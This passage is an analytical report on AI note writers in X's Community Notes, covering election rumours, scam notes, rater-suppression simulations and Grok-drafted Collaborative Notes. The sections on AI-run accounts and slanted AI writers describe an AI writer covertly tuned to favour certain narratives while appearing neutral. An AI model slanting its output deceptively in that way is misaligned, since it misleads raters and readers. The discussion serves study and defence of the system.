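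The Community Writer's selection of posts explains less of these gaps than one might expect. Its Notable Post Model discards most of the largest feed, but a discarded post can still be selected if a reader explicitly requests a note and the post moves into a smaller feed. In the XL feed, which requires one such request, the model kept 64.9% of the posts that had a Helpful human note. When one of these posts received no AI note, the most likely reasons are that the language models declined to write one or that a filter blocked the draft. Other developers' AI writers draw on fewer posts, since they work mostly from the two smallest feeds.

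X could narrow this gap by putting more posts into the feeds, so it isn't evidence that machines can't write the missing notes.

### Labels that AI writers can't use

Note writers must label each post as misleading or not misleading. The second label is for posts that seem accurate but would benefit from context, such as a real photograph that readers keep misdating. In the public data from September 2025 to March 2026, R Street Institute found that AI writers labelled every post misleading, while people did so in 82.4% of their notes. The institute attributes this to X's programming interface, which doesn't let AI writers submit the other label.

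The remaining 17.6% of human notes, about 69,000 over the seven months, are of a type that AI writers can't offer. This figure counts proposed notes and doesn't measure how many of them helped anyone.

People and AI writers also give different reasons for calling a post misleading. People tagged 23.9% of their notes as dealing with outdated information, compared with 9.4% for AI writers, and 8.6% as dealing with satire, compared with 2.8%. R Street Institute concludes that people retain an advantage in both areas because such posts require cultural knowledge or a sense of time. The tags only weakly support that conclusion, since they show which posts writers take on rather than how well writers handle those posts. In the same data, 25.9% of AI notes that mentioned satire or jokes became Helpful, compared with 6.6% of human notes. AI writers may have picked easier cases, but these figures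 don't show that people handle such posts better.

The widest relative gap is in the tag "other", which people put on 14.8% of their notes and AI writers on 0.2%. X's list of reasons covers the problems its designers expected, so a contributor who uses a note for something else has to choose the nearest reason or "other". New uses of notes might therefore show up under "other".

### Crypto fraud, spam and copied posts

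Contributors also use notes to warn readers about scams and spam and to credit the creators of copied posts. Li and colleagues mentioned these unplanned uses.

Suppose an account with the name and logo of a well-known cryptocurrency exchange announces a giveaway. The post links to a website that asks visitors to connect their digital wallets, which would let the operator empty them. No newspaper has checked the announcement, and the website may be a day old. A contributor who has seen the trick before can recognise it at once, look up the website's address on a scam-detection service and link to the result.

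An AI writer has more obstacles to get past:

- A reader has to flag or question the post before it enters a feed. Many people who recognise a scam will simply block the account.
- The feeds favour posts with many views, and a scam with a small audience may never collect the ten or so ratings that a Helpful note needs.
- The model has to see that the danger lies in the link, since the text may contain no claim that it can look up.
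- It also needs an adequate source, without which it may decline to write.

R Street Institute counted 1,697 citations of web3antivirus.io, the website of a browser extension that detects crypto scams, in human notes. Only X itself and the English Wikipedia were cited more often. The site was not among the ten domains that AI writers cited most, which were X, Wikipedia, YouTube, Instagram, the fact-checking site Snopes and five news organisations. R Street Institute takes this difference as a sign that human contributors use notes heavily against crypto spam, while AI writers largely leave it alone.

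People cite so many different sources that the third most cited one received only 0.3% of the roughly 530,900 links in human notes. Even if every citation came from a separate note, those notes would make up about 0.4% of human notes. The true number of scam warnings must be higher, since contributors can cite other services and 12.2% of human notes contain no link. But the count covers all proposed notes, including those that raters rejected or ignored. A few dedicated volunteers, or people who wanted to advertise the extension, could have produced much of it by pasting the same link many times.

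There isn't even a rough count of copied posts. People are suited to writing notes on them for a different reason. A stolen video can be entirely accurate, but an AI writer would have to label the post misleading, which poorly describes a true video posted under the wrong name. A contributor who follows the artist can recognise the work and link to the original.

Automated systems may be able to do this work too. Software can check a web address against a list of known frauds more easily than it can judge a political claim, and the Community Writer already compares images in posts with images in sources. An AI writer that specialised in scams should even do well under X's quota, since the left and the right both dislike fraud and would probably agree on the notes. R Street Institute's data ends in March 2026, and a developer may have built such a writer since. People were the first to realise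 that notes could warn of fraud, but they may not always write these warnings better than machines do.

### What a missing human note means

The 42% of posts with no human proposal could be a sign that the AI notes serve readers well. Miller and colleagues interpret it this way, writing that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to propose an alternative.

An AI note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, so several people must have approved any note that reaches that status. But many raters couldn't have written a better one, because they haven't earned the right to write notes. For those who have, approving a note takes a moment, while writing one means finding sources and drafting. A contributor might think the AI note mediocre and still not write another.

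Many human writers probably also never saw the post. X shows readers' requests for notes to its "top writers", a small minority. AI writers receive the requested posts in a feed, whereas most human writers have to find such posts while browsing.

Writing notes is also discouraging. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that about 10% of notes ever appear under a post, and that researchers know relatively little about why people contribute. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that the share of note writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. This decline came well before AI writers arrived, so satisfaction with AI notes can't explain it.

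X's account also contains a tension. Miller and colleagues also say AI writing is additive, meaning it extends coverage beyond what people would have achieved. If contributors were ready to write a note but held back because a good one was already there, the AI note replaced a human note and added little coverage. If nobody would have written one, the AI note did add coverage, but the lack of a human alternative is no evidence of how satisfied people were. Each explanation may hold for some posts, but the same post can't count fully towards both claims.

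R Street Institute's monthly totals give some support to the view that AI notes add to human notes rather than replace them. People kept writing roughly 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September to February, while AI output grew from 93 notes to 8,109. But AI writers produced only about a tenth of all notes in February, and steady totals could hide human writers moving to posts that AI writers had not covered.

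X could find out whether AI notes are taking the place of human ones by holding back AI notes from a random sample of posts for several hours and counting how many of those posts received a human note. If few did, most of the 42% would otherwise have had no note. Independent judges could also compare the human notes with the AI notes held back from the same posts.

### How a minority of raters can block notes

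Anyone who wants to control which notes appear has a reason to influence the ratings. The bridging algorithm stops one political camp from publishing a note by itself, but it also gives each camp some power to block notes by withholding approval.

Truong and colleagues at Indiana University measured how many dishonest raters it would take to exploit this. They used a simulation because nobody knows which real raters are acting in bad faith or how helpful each real note is. Each simulated note had a true helpfulness and a true political leaning, and each simulated rater had a leniency and a viewpoint. The simulation contained 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. To make the activity realistic, the team copied the uneven spread of ratings in X's public data, which held about 133 million ratings in June 2025. They ran X's open-source algorithm on the simulated ratings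 and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

When every rater had rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistic, patchy ratings, it left roughly 30–40% of them unpublished, even though every rater was honest.

Next, they turned some of the raters into "bad raters", who marked down helpful notes with a particular political leaning and otherwise behaved normally. Depending on the conditions, bad raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to keep 90% of the targeted helpful notes from appearing. Fewer were needed when the honest raters were already polarised or chose notes according to political leaning. In the simplest case, with 20% bad raters, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while other notes were hardly affected.

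X filters out the ratings of anyone whose judgments match the notes' final outcomes less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter caught bad raters only while they were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings matched those outcomes, and the filter no longer removed them.

These results show that the algorithm could fail in this way, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it on X. Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the attackers. The bad raters always know which notes are truly helpful, and in the main tests they never miss an opportunity. The simulation also assigns notes to raters at random, so the bad raters show no suspicious pattern of joint activity. X searches for such patterns and would have more to find with a real group. However, random assignment also works against the attackers, because a real group could choose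 which notes to rate.

The percentages can mislead in both directions. X's data contained 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts, which is a lot for anyone to organise. But only a fraction of raters will see a given note, and some rate far more than others. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which used the public notes and ratings from 2021 to 2025, found that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. They are choosier about what they rate and considerably more polarised than contributors as a whole. The study also reran X's production algorithm with different pools of raters and concluded that the set of displayed notes is structurally unstable.

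The very active raters may all be sincere, which would make the problem harder. A few hundred enthusiasts who share a grievance could affect notes in much the same way as an organised campaign, but removing them, unlike removing a campaign, would mean excluding people for their opinions and so would be harder to justify.

### Defences against coordinated rating

Besides the filter on raters' records and the search for groups who rate together, X has several other defences, including a gate that R Street Institute describes. If a note's early ratings divide sharply along political lines, the gate keeps it from becoming Helpful, even when most of the ratings are positive. The note stays in Needs More Ratings, where support from the other side could still make it Helpful. The gate works well against a camp trying to push its own note through, but it doesn't help an accurate note that one camp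 has marked down.

A note that a group has blocked is also hard for an outsider to distinguish from one that raters found unconvincing. It usually ends up in Needs More Ratings with the great majority of all notes, most of which nobody has tried to suppress.

A platform can compare volunteers' ratings with those of randomly sampled raters to tell these cases apart, because an organised group can choose which notes to rate but not whom the platform samples. If the volunteers reject a note that the random sample finds helpful, the platform has a reason to look more closely, though volunteers who know the subject well may have good grounds to disagree. The comparison becomes less reliable if the group controls enough accounts to make up a noticeable part of the sample.

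Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes with one political leaning, which coordinated suppression caused in their simulations. The platform would need to know each note's leaning, but the algorithm's estimates can be inaccurate, so they recommend that somebody outside the system check the leanings. They also propose a filter aimed at raters who undervalue published notes.

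X says anyone can audit the system using its public code and data, and both studies above depended on that access. Truong and colleagues couldn't run the same test on Meta or TikTok, because neither company gives researchers its data or algorithm.

### AI-run accounts and slanted AI writers

X doesn't allow AI note writers to rate notes, and their operators must verify an email address and a phone number. These rules cover accounts declared as automated, so they don't stop someone from using AI to run accounts that appear to belong to ordinary people.

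Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, addressed this risk in March 2026. Meta had asked which countries to leave out if it expanded its own notes programme beyond the United States. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommended initially leaving out countries with a record of large, coordinated disinformation networks, and adding them only after tests, including simulated attacks, have shown that Meta's safeguards work.

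The Board is concerned about AI partly because of scale. When an attack needs thousands of accounts, the work of creating and running them is a defence. The Board warns that AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, greatly reduce that work. It supports this warning with the finding that 5–20% of raters can suppress notes, but doesn't mention that the figure comes from simulated ratings, so readers could easily think researchers had observed it on X.

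Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors' behaviour and had not detected any coordinated gaming. Contributors need an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list. Random admission is a sensible precaution because a group that applies together can't count on getting in together. It would do less against an operator who can submit thousands of applications and wait. The Board said it couldn't tell whether the safeguards were adequate because Meta had given it only limited data, some of it in confidence.

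The Board also warns that someone could tune an AI note writer to favour certain narratives or frame evidence selectively, "all while appearing neutral". It adds that most AI systems learn from overlapping data, so their notes could come to use similar reasoning and crowd out minority views. Meta replied that it has no plans to admit AI note writers. Its contributors may use AI to help them write, but a person has to submit each note and counts as its author. That rule makes the person responsible for the note but doesn't ensure that they checked what the AI wrote.

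The Board based these warnings on X's programme and on evidence from outside groups, and it didn't test any AI writer. Some of those groups have an interest in the outcome. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, says in *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* that it gave evidence and that the opinion cites it widely. Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers with notes in the United States, so fact-checkers have reason to stress notes' weaknesses. Their criticism may still be right, and the risk of slanted writers is plausible even without it.

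Raters would probably notice a crude slant. If an AI writer favoured the left, raters on the right would object, and the bridging algorithm would hold its notes back. A slant in the choice of subjects is harder to catch. For example, a mining company could secretly control an AI writer that corrects exaggerated claims by the company's critics but never those by its supporters. Each note could be accurate and well sourced, so careful raters on both sides would be right to approve it. Raters judge one note at a time, but the bias would show only when someone compared hundreds of the writer's notes.

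X labels AI-written notes on the rating form, but the label doesn't identify who operates the AI writer. R Street Institute warned in June 2026 that a few high-volume operators could introduce a consistent bias, and that their identities and models were unknown. X could reduce this risk by requiring operators to identify themselves and by publishing which subjects each AI writer chooses over time. Neither step would reveal an AI-run account that had enrolled as an ordinary contributor. The algorithm would infer a viewpoint from that account's ratings, as it does for everyone, and count its approval as a person's.

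## Election rumours in 2026: first-hand knowledge and missing agreement

Li and colleagues expected people to remain useful as note writers for breaking news and for subjects that need specialist or first-hand knowledge. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a good test of that prediction. Election rumours often start with an event at a polling station or counting centre, and somebody there may know what happened long before anyone publishes it. Elections also divide people by party, so they test whether raters can agree on a note once somebody has found the facts.

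### An AI writer built by a specialist

DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several election cycles, described her AI note writer for the midterms on 18 October 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The bot watches readers' requests for notes and looks for posts about US elections.
2. Language models sort these posts, and the bot searches for evidence about the ones it pursues.
3. The models draft a correction and check one another's work.
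4. DiResta reads the note and decides whether to submit it to X's raters.

She kept the last step because the bot was new and still made odd mistakes. She approves drafts before the raters do and doesn't base her decision on what they will like, so she can stop a well-written note that relies on a bad source. Counting the drafts she rejected or changed would show how much this step adds.

Her knowledge also matters before any draft exists. The same rumours about dead voters, dumped ballots, suspicious machines and corrupt election workers return every year, with only the places and details changed. Someone who knows the pattern can build a bot that recognises a new version early. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan publicly documents the daily work of another AI writer. Specialists can therefore contribute to notes by designing and supervising a bot, without writing the notes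 themselves.

### Facts that the bot could not reach

Some false election claims concern rules, such as when the polls close, when a postal ballot must arrive or what identification a voter needs. A bot can usually check these against an official website. Rumours about events are much harder to check. If someone films a worker carrying a box out of a counting centre at midnight and posts the video as proof of fraud, the bot has to work out where and when this happened, what the post alleges and what was in the box.

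Even when an official has already answered a rumour, a fact-checking bot may not be able to retrieve the answer. Many state and local government websites block automated retrieval, and officials often reply on Facebook or X, where a person can read posts that the bot may not be able to. X charges for automated access to posts, so the developer of a volunteer bot has to pay to retrieve an official's correction there. Otherwise, the bot can't use the information until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it on a page the bot can open.

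Better access could solve these problems. Election offices could give fact-checking bots access, and X could waive its fees. X's own Community Writer can already search X, so it should be able to find an official's reply there.

Better access doesn't help until somebody asks the worker or looks at the log to find out what was in the box. On election day, the officials who could do this are busy running the election. In 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a website called Rumor Control, which answered viral claims about the vote. Its staff were in touch with local officials and had time to write up what they learned. A language model could have cited that website but couldn't have gathered the information on it. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* suggests that AI agents may soon contact election officials themselves, which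 would get questions to officials faster, although an official would still have to find the answer.

Language models can also be wrong about the present because their training data is old. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written note that dated an incident with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Another called Trump a private citizen. Raters kept both notes from appearing. In these cases people did supply knowledge that the models lacked, though nearly any adult in the US could have done so.

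### Whether contributors supply local knowledge

The bot's difficulties show that AI writers depend on people at the scene, but those people aren't necessarily Community Notes contributors. The people who know what happened are mostly election officials and local reporters, and contributors, like the bot, often find and link to what they have reported.

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined notes from before March 2025, all written by people. At least 25.9% of the notes cited news outlets, 17.4% cited posts on X and 8.9% cited Wikipedia. Only 3.5% cited professional fact-checks. Some of the posts on X may be a witness's photographs or a county clerk's statements, but the figures don't separate these from ordinary posts. A contributor who has seen something in person can publish a photograph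 and link to it, but contributors write under aliases, so raters would have to decide whether to trust a stranger.

The aliases also make it hard to count experts. An outsider can't tell whether a note on ballot deadlines came from an election lawyer or a hobbyist, and X publishes nothing about contributors' occupations.

One successful note from the midterms seems to draw on local knowledge. A post accused 30 San Diego voters of registering illegally by giving rented mailboxes at a UPS store as their home addresses. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), the note pointed out that the addresses were real homes in the development where the store stands. A neighbour would have known this at once, but so would anyone who looked carefully at a map or property records, which an AI writer could also do.

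First-hand knowledge therefore seems essential to correcting new rumours, but there is little evidence that volunteers bring much of it to Community Notes. People have a clearer advantage in access to sources, since they can open a website that blocks automated systems, read an official's Facebook page or telephone the county.

### Sixty notes on the Los Angeles count

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, people falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The facts were public within days, but raters still didn't agree on a note about the claim.

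The rumour came from a screenshot taken between two updates to the Associated Press's automated feed on the night of 3 June. The feed loaded new totals for one group of candidates, then loaded the totals for the group that included Pratt a minute later. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than the incumbent, Karen Bass (12,850), or Nithya Raman (9,521). Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles under the Trump administration, reviewed the county's published results and said that every candidate had received votes in every update.

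*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* counts 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, in data downloaded on 10 June. The posts had about 25 million views in total. None of the 60 notes became Helpful, although 51 correctly said that the claim was false, and many cited the county's results or data that matched them. Thirteen notes came entirely from AI writers, and people wrote most of the others.

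NoteTracker, a dashboard at Toronto Metropolitan University, classified nearly all of these notes as deadlocked among raters rather than short of ratings. They needed approval from both political camps and didn't get it, so a better-informed human writer or a faster bot wouldn't have made much difference.

Some raters in one camp probably refused to believe the vote totals. Others may have accepted the totals but disliked a note's tone, or felt that it answered an expression of suspicion with a statistic. DiResta has seen raters dismiss well-established facts as opinion when the facts are politically inconvenient. Separating the tags on these notes by the raters' viewpoint would show how often that happened here, and X publishes the data needed to do this.

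A post's audience also affects who rates the notes on it. Contributors mostly find notes on posts they see, and a post claiming that an election was stolen spreads most among people inclined to believe it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes posters on X asking their followers to rate notes as unhelpful. A deadlock can therefore include raters defending an account they like as well as contributors who weighed the evidence and disagreed.

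X's AI first made the rumour look better supported. A Collaborative Note (which AI drafts and contributors help to revise) on a post with 2.9 million views said that results "show a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes while others did". It cited NBC News and Wikipedia. The AI had confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites briefly displayed, but it hadn't established whether the display was complete. Later versions of the note were accurate. Grok also first called the result anomalous, while allowing that the data might be incomplete, and rejected the claim only after corrections had appeared online.

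Neither the mistaken Collaborative Note nor any of the eight notes that defended the rumour became Helpful. The agreement requirement that blocked 51 accurate corrections also kept these notes off the posts. Under a simple majority vote, the result would have depended on who rated the notes, and some of these posts might have carried notes defending the rumour.

The same thing happened in 2024, before X allowed AI writers. A false story about immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, eating pets went four days on X without a proposed note, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk says X users fight falsehoods*. A volunteer then wrote one explaining that the police and city officials, who had local knowledge, had debunked the story, but the note did not get enough votes to appear.

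### More than a hundred notes on one politician

A later rumour falsely claimed that James Talarico, a Democratic politician from Texas, had been in a mental institution. Elon Musk, who owns X, helped spread it. Contributors and AI writers proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts. When DiResta checked, about 2% of those notes had reached Helpful status.

That rate is low, but it may understate how often readers saw a correction. A post needs only one Helpful note, so two or three Helpful notes could mean that two or three of the most-viewed posts had a correction. The rate is also a poor measure of the notes' quality, since most notes on a post with many notes will not be rated Helpful even if raters like them all.

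The note from DiResta's own bot had received five ratings, about half of what a Helpful note usually needs, and had not reached the deadlock seen in Los Angeles. Raters' attention was divided among many notes on the same few posts, and another accurate draft could spread the ratings more thinly. An AI writer therefore adds more on a false post that nobody has answered.

### How often election corrections appear

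On 19 October 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, an American watchdog that rates the credibility of news sites, collected 189 posts that spread false claims about the midterms. The claims came from a list of 27 that NewsGuard had already debunked. IBTimes UK reported that 13 of the posts carried a note the next day and 176, or 93.1%, did not.

One of the posts without a note presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud in favour of Democrats. A judge had ordered the extension because a new rule had confused voters about where to vote, and the Texas Supreme Court suspended it the same night. The post stayed up for more than seven months and gathered over 270,000 views. Court orders explained the extension, so correcting the post required no secret local knowledge. Musk's account had advanced four of the false claims and received no note on any of them. A doctored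 picture of a pro-Trump billboard, shared by a liberal user, also went uncorrected.

The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes NewsGuard as saying X failed to flag 93.1% "of false claims". NewsGuard calculated the percentage from posts, so a rumour repeated in twenty posts counts twenty times. It also counted only displayed notes. A post without a displayed note may have had no proposed note, a note with too few ratings or a note that divided its raters, and each would need a different remedy. The posts came from NewsGuard's own list of debunked claims and aren't a random sample of election falsehoods on X.

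NewsGuard had earlier checked the 250 posts with the most engagement about the Israel–Hamas war in October 2023, and found notes on 32% of them. That share is much higher, but posts with the most engagement are also the most likely to attract raters.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's far larger study, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, covers 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to 1 March 2025. They used keywords to find notes about four national elections and compared them with all notes from the same weeks, from a month before each vote to a week after it.

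| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The gap is widest in the United States, where election notes succeeded less than half as often as notes in general. In the other three countries, they succeeded about three-quarters as often. The second column includes election notes, so the gap between elections and other subjects must be somewhat larger than the table shows. Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation succeeded far more often than either group, at 39%.

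The American figure of 6.9% happens to match the share of false posts on which NewsGuard found a note. But the American figure is a share of proposed notes, so comparing the two can't show whether matters improved or worsened after AI writers arrived.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also studied thirteen countries to test whether X's viewpoint scale captures local politics outside the United States. They placed X accounts on a political map according to which members of parliament they followed. They then tested whether an author's place on the country's main political divide predicted the sign of the viewpoint factor of notes on that author's posts. The average score was 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the divide X's system found also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

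X's algorithm thus works much as its designers intended in quite different countries. The drawback is that notes are least likely to appear on the issues that divide each country most, and elections bring out those divisions.

The study's title says that Community Notes "undermoderate" polarising content, which assumes that many of the missing notes deserved to appear, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check each unpublished note for accuracy. Election notes may fail more often partly because more of them are partisan complaints. In the Los Angeles case, somebody did read the notes and found most of them correct. Citing good sources also seems to help. In the United States, notes that cited a professional fact-check became Helpful 21.3% of the time, well above average.

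### How quotas favour easier subjects

The viewpoint scale may also explain why notes on non-political posts succeed more often. Most ratings concern political posts, so the algorithm mainly learns raters' politics. Raters from the left and the right may agree on a note that corrects a football statistic because politics has nothing to do with it, and the algorithm counts this as agreement across viewpoints. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti offer this as one possible reason why 18.5% of the non-political posts with proposed notes had a Helpful one, compared with 11.9% of the political posts. They could study only posts that were still online, and people often delete their posts after a note appears on them, so the true figures may differ.

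An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which makes this difference valuable. Take a bot with 100 counted notes on elections, of which 7 became Helpful and 3 Not Helpful. Its hit rate is 4%, which allows no more than 15 notes a day. Now suppose it also writes 100 notes about scams, with 39 Helpful and 3 rejected. Its hit rate becomes:

(7 + 39 − 3 − 3) ÷ 200 = 20%

That is enough for the maximum of 500 notes a day. The 7 is close to the success rate Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for American election notes, and the 39 is close to the rate they found for scam notes. The rejections are invented for the example.

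The bot could use the larger quota it gains from easy notes to write difficult ones about elections. DiResta's bot took up health questions for this reason. But each failed election note lowers the rate again, and a developer who cares only about volume would do best to drop elections. A small quota hurts most in the last days of a campaign, when dozens of accounts may repeat the same rumour within hours.

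Quotas can also narrow what a note says. DiResta had hoped that her bot could explain how election rumours work. A note about one stolen mailbag, for instance, could include research on how rare voter fraud is. Raters often reject notes that go beyond the specific claim, and they may be right to, since general evidence about fraud doesn't show what happened to that mailbag. But a narrow correction doesn't prepare readers for the next version of the rumour.

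Quotas for AI writers strengthen a preference for easy subjects that human volunteers already had. In a sample from election day in 2024, Poynter (2024) found that the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial. Claims that technology companies were biased came next. Reported problems at polling places, where a correction might have affected whether somebody voted, were more sensitive.

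### Why X might keep the requirement

X could publish more election corrections by lowering the helpfulness score a note needs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the amount of polarising content left without a note is partly X's choice, because X sets the threshold and the penalties in the scoring formula.

The argument against lowering the agreement requirement is that agreement makes notes credible to readers who distrust fact-checkers. If X displayed notes that only the left had approved, readers on the right would have good reason to treat all notes as partisan, including the ones about scams and fake photographs that they now accept. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which people trusted notes more than warnings from expert fact-checkers and were less likely to become entrenched in their views. The requirement has hindered DiResta's own notes, but she still supports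 Community Notes as an addition to professional fact-checking. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) takes its title from the dilemma.

This is a good argument for the notes that appear, but it doesn't apply to the 29 posts about Los Angeles, none of which carried a correction. The lack of a note could even mislead people who saw those posts. Musk said in 2024 that on X "everybody gets checked, including me", and a reader who believes that may assume a post without a note has passed the check.

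The research on trust also doesn't establish how high the threshold should be, because it compares displayed notes with other kinds of correction. X could test this by showing a random group of readers deadlocked notes that independent fact-checkers have confirmed, with a label saying that raters disagree. It could then measure whether those readers come to trust other notes less. If readers on both sides still trusted other notes as much, X would be withholding accurate election corrections for little benefit.

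Raters can also agree on a note because it avoids a verdict. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta ended third-party fact-checking there. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported afterwards that Meta's notes reached politicians' posts but did not always check facts. Added context can be useful, but a false claim about a vote count goes uncorrected if the note never says it is false.

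Meta's Oversight Board is more cautious about elections abroad. It advises Meta not to introduce notes before or during a major election if political institutions are at significant risk and Meta has found its safeguards insufficient in its own tests. Where professional fact-checkers still work with the platform, they can publish a correction without waiting for the two sides to agree.

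## Collaborative Notes: contributors correct an AI draft

The mistaken note on the Los Angeles vote count was a Collaborative Note, a type that X began testing on 5 February 2026. Grok writes the first draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then replace it with a new version. Contributors can therefore tell the AI what is wrong with a note, while raters of ordinary notes can give feedback only through ratings and tags.

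### From a request to a revised note

At launch, only top writers could start a Collaborative Note, and only on posts in English. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reported that a top writer's request for a note now also triggered an AI draft. Contributors needed a Writing Impact of at least 2 to suggest changes. This score weighs their Helpful notes against their rejected ones, and top writers have at least 10. Anyone can see a note's earlier versions, according to Semana's *Red social X implementa novedad con las notas colaborativas*, and X publishes the code and data.

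X later relaxed both requirements. Contributors with a Writing Impact of 5 can now request a Collaborative Note, and anyone allowed to write notes can suggest changes unless their score is negative.

Collaborative Notes lets top writers hand the research and drafting to Grok, which helps with posts they don't get round to. *Request a Note* (2025) found that top writers responded with a note on only 12% of the posts where readers had asked for one. Raters found those notes more helpful and less polarised than others, partly because top writers picked posts that were actually misleading.

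Suppose a top writer requests a note on our flood photograph. Grok examines the post, the replies, the image and any existing notes, then drafts a note that dates the picture to 2019. Automated checks reject a draft if it contains spam or a language model scores it low for accuracy, and Grok can try up to ten times. A contributor who knows the town then suggests that the flood happened in 2017 and links to the local newspaper. The system considers whether the story has changed, whether to adopt the suggestion and whether the new version would differ enough from the old. If the note changes, the contributor receives a notification and can check whether the suggestion was adopted and why, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026).

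Each version counts as a new note and needs at least five ratings before X scores it. The system readily replaces a version that raters have rejected, but seldom replaces one rated Helpful unless that version turns out to be inaccurate. The note's status becomes final after two weeks without a change.

Contributors can suggest changes to a Collaborative Note, but only the AI can edit the text. On Wikipedia, a volunteer who spots a wrong date can correct it directly. Raters still decide whether the note appears under the post. Miller and colleagues call human contributors the "ultimate authority" of Community Notes, which is true of what X displays but not of how a Collaborative Note is worded. If Grok doesn't adopt a good suggestion, the contributor can only rate the note unhelpful, suggest the change again or write a separate note.

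### What contributors asked for

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, by Soham De, Isaac Slaughter and five colleagues at the University of Washington, examines every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026. The data covers 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. De and his co-author Martin Saveski had worked with X's staff on the 2025 proposal for AI note writers.

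Only about 10,600 of these, or one in twenty, were written suggestions. The researchers don't report how many notes received one, but at least 45% of versions must have had none, because there were far fewer suggestions than versions.

Two researchers sorted a sample of suggestions by hand to develop categories, and GPT-5.5 then classified the rest. On a separate test sample, the model agreed with the researchers nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The table leaves out 143 suggestions that were too short or unclear to classify.

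| What the contributor did | Share of suggestions | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged a claim in the note | 40.1% | The full clip shows she was talking about Israel |
| Commented on the programme's rules or whether a note was needed | 21.4% | This post doesn't need a note |
| Asked for or added context | 15.7% | Explain how net worth differs from cash |
| Criticised a source | 7.3% | Wikipedia isn't reliable enough |
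| Expressed an opinion or insult | 6.7% | Why are you defending this man? |
| Objected to the use of AI | 4.8% | Stop doing AI notes |
| Edited the wording or layout | 4.1% | Put the sources on a new line |

About 63% of contributors' suggestions for Grok's notes dealt with claims, context or sources, and only 4% with wording. But many of the substantive suggestions came without evidence. Across all types of suggestion, 13% included a link and another 38% gave a checkable detail, such as a name or date. The rest included nothing to check.

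The better suggestions contained the kind of knowledge that Li and colleagues hoped people would supply. One contributor pointed out that a video of someone dancing on a train in Shibuya, Tokyo, dated from October 2024 rather than 2026, and named its creator. Grok could search for that information, but it would first have to flag the date as doubtful.

For each of 7,004 suggestions, the Washington team asked Grok 4.20 to compare the old and new versions of the note and judge whether the revision reflected the suggestion. By this measure, Grok had adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of edits to wording, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of opinions and insults. It also adopted specific instructions more often than vague complaints.

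The adoption figures are less reliable than the categories. The researchers used X's own prompt for this step, so a version of Grok was judging Grok's revisions, and they don't mention having people check its answers. The prompt also required the model to answer "no" when in doubt, which may have made the rates too low.

More importantly, if a contributor confidently gives the wrong year for the flood, Grok may put it in the note. The researchers did not fact-check the versions, so we don't know how often adopted suggestions corrected errors and how often they introduced them.

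### Whether the revisions helped

The Washington team used X's public code to calculate a helpfulness score for each version with enough ratings. On average, both the final version and the best version of a note scored higher than the first. Notes that went through seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three, though scores often fell from one version to the next before recovering.

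The comparison with the highest-scoring version is weak evidence. A score based on a few ratings depends partly on who happened to rate the note, so the highest of several scores will usually be higher than the first even if the text never improves.

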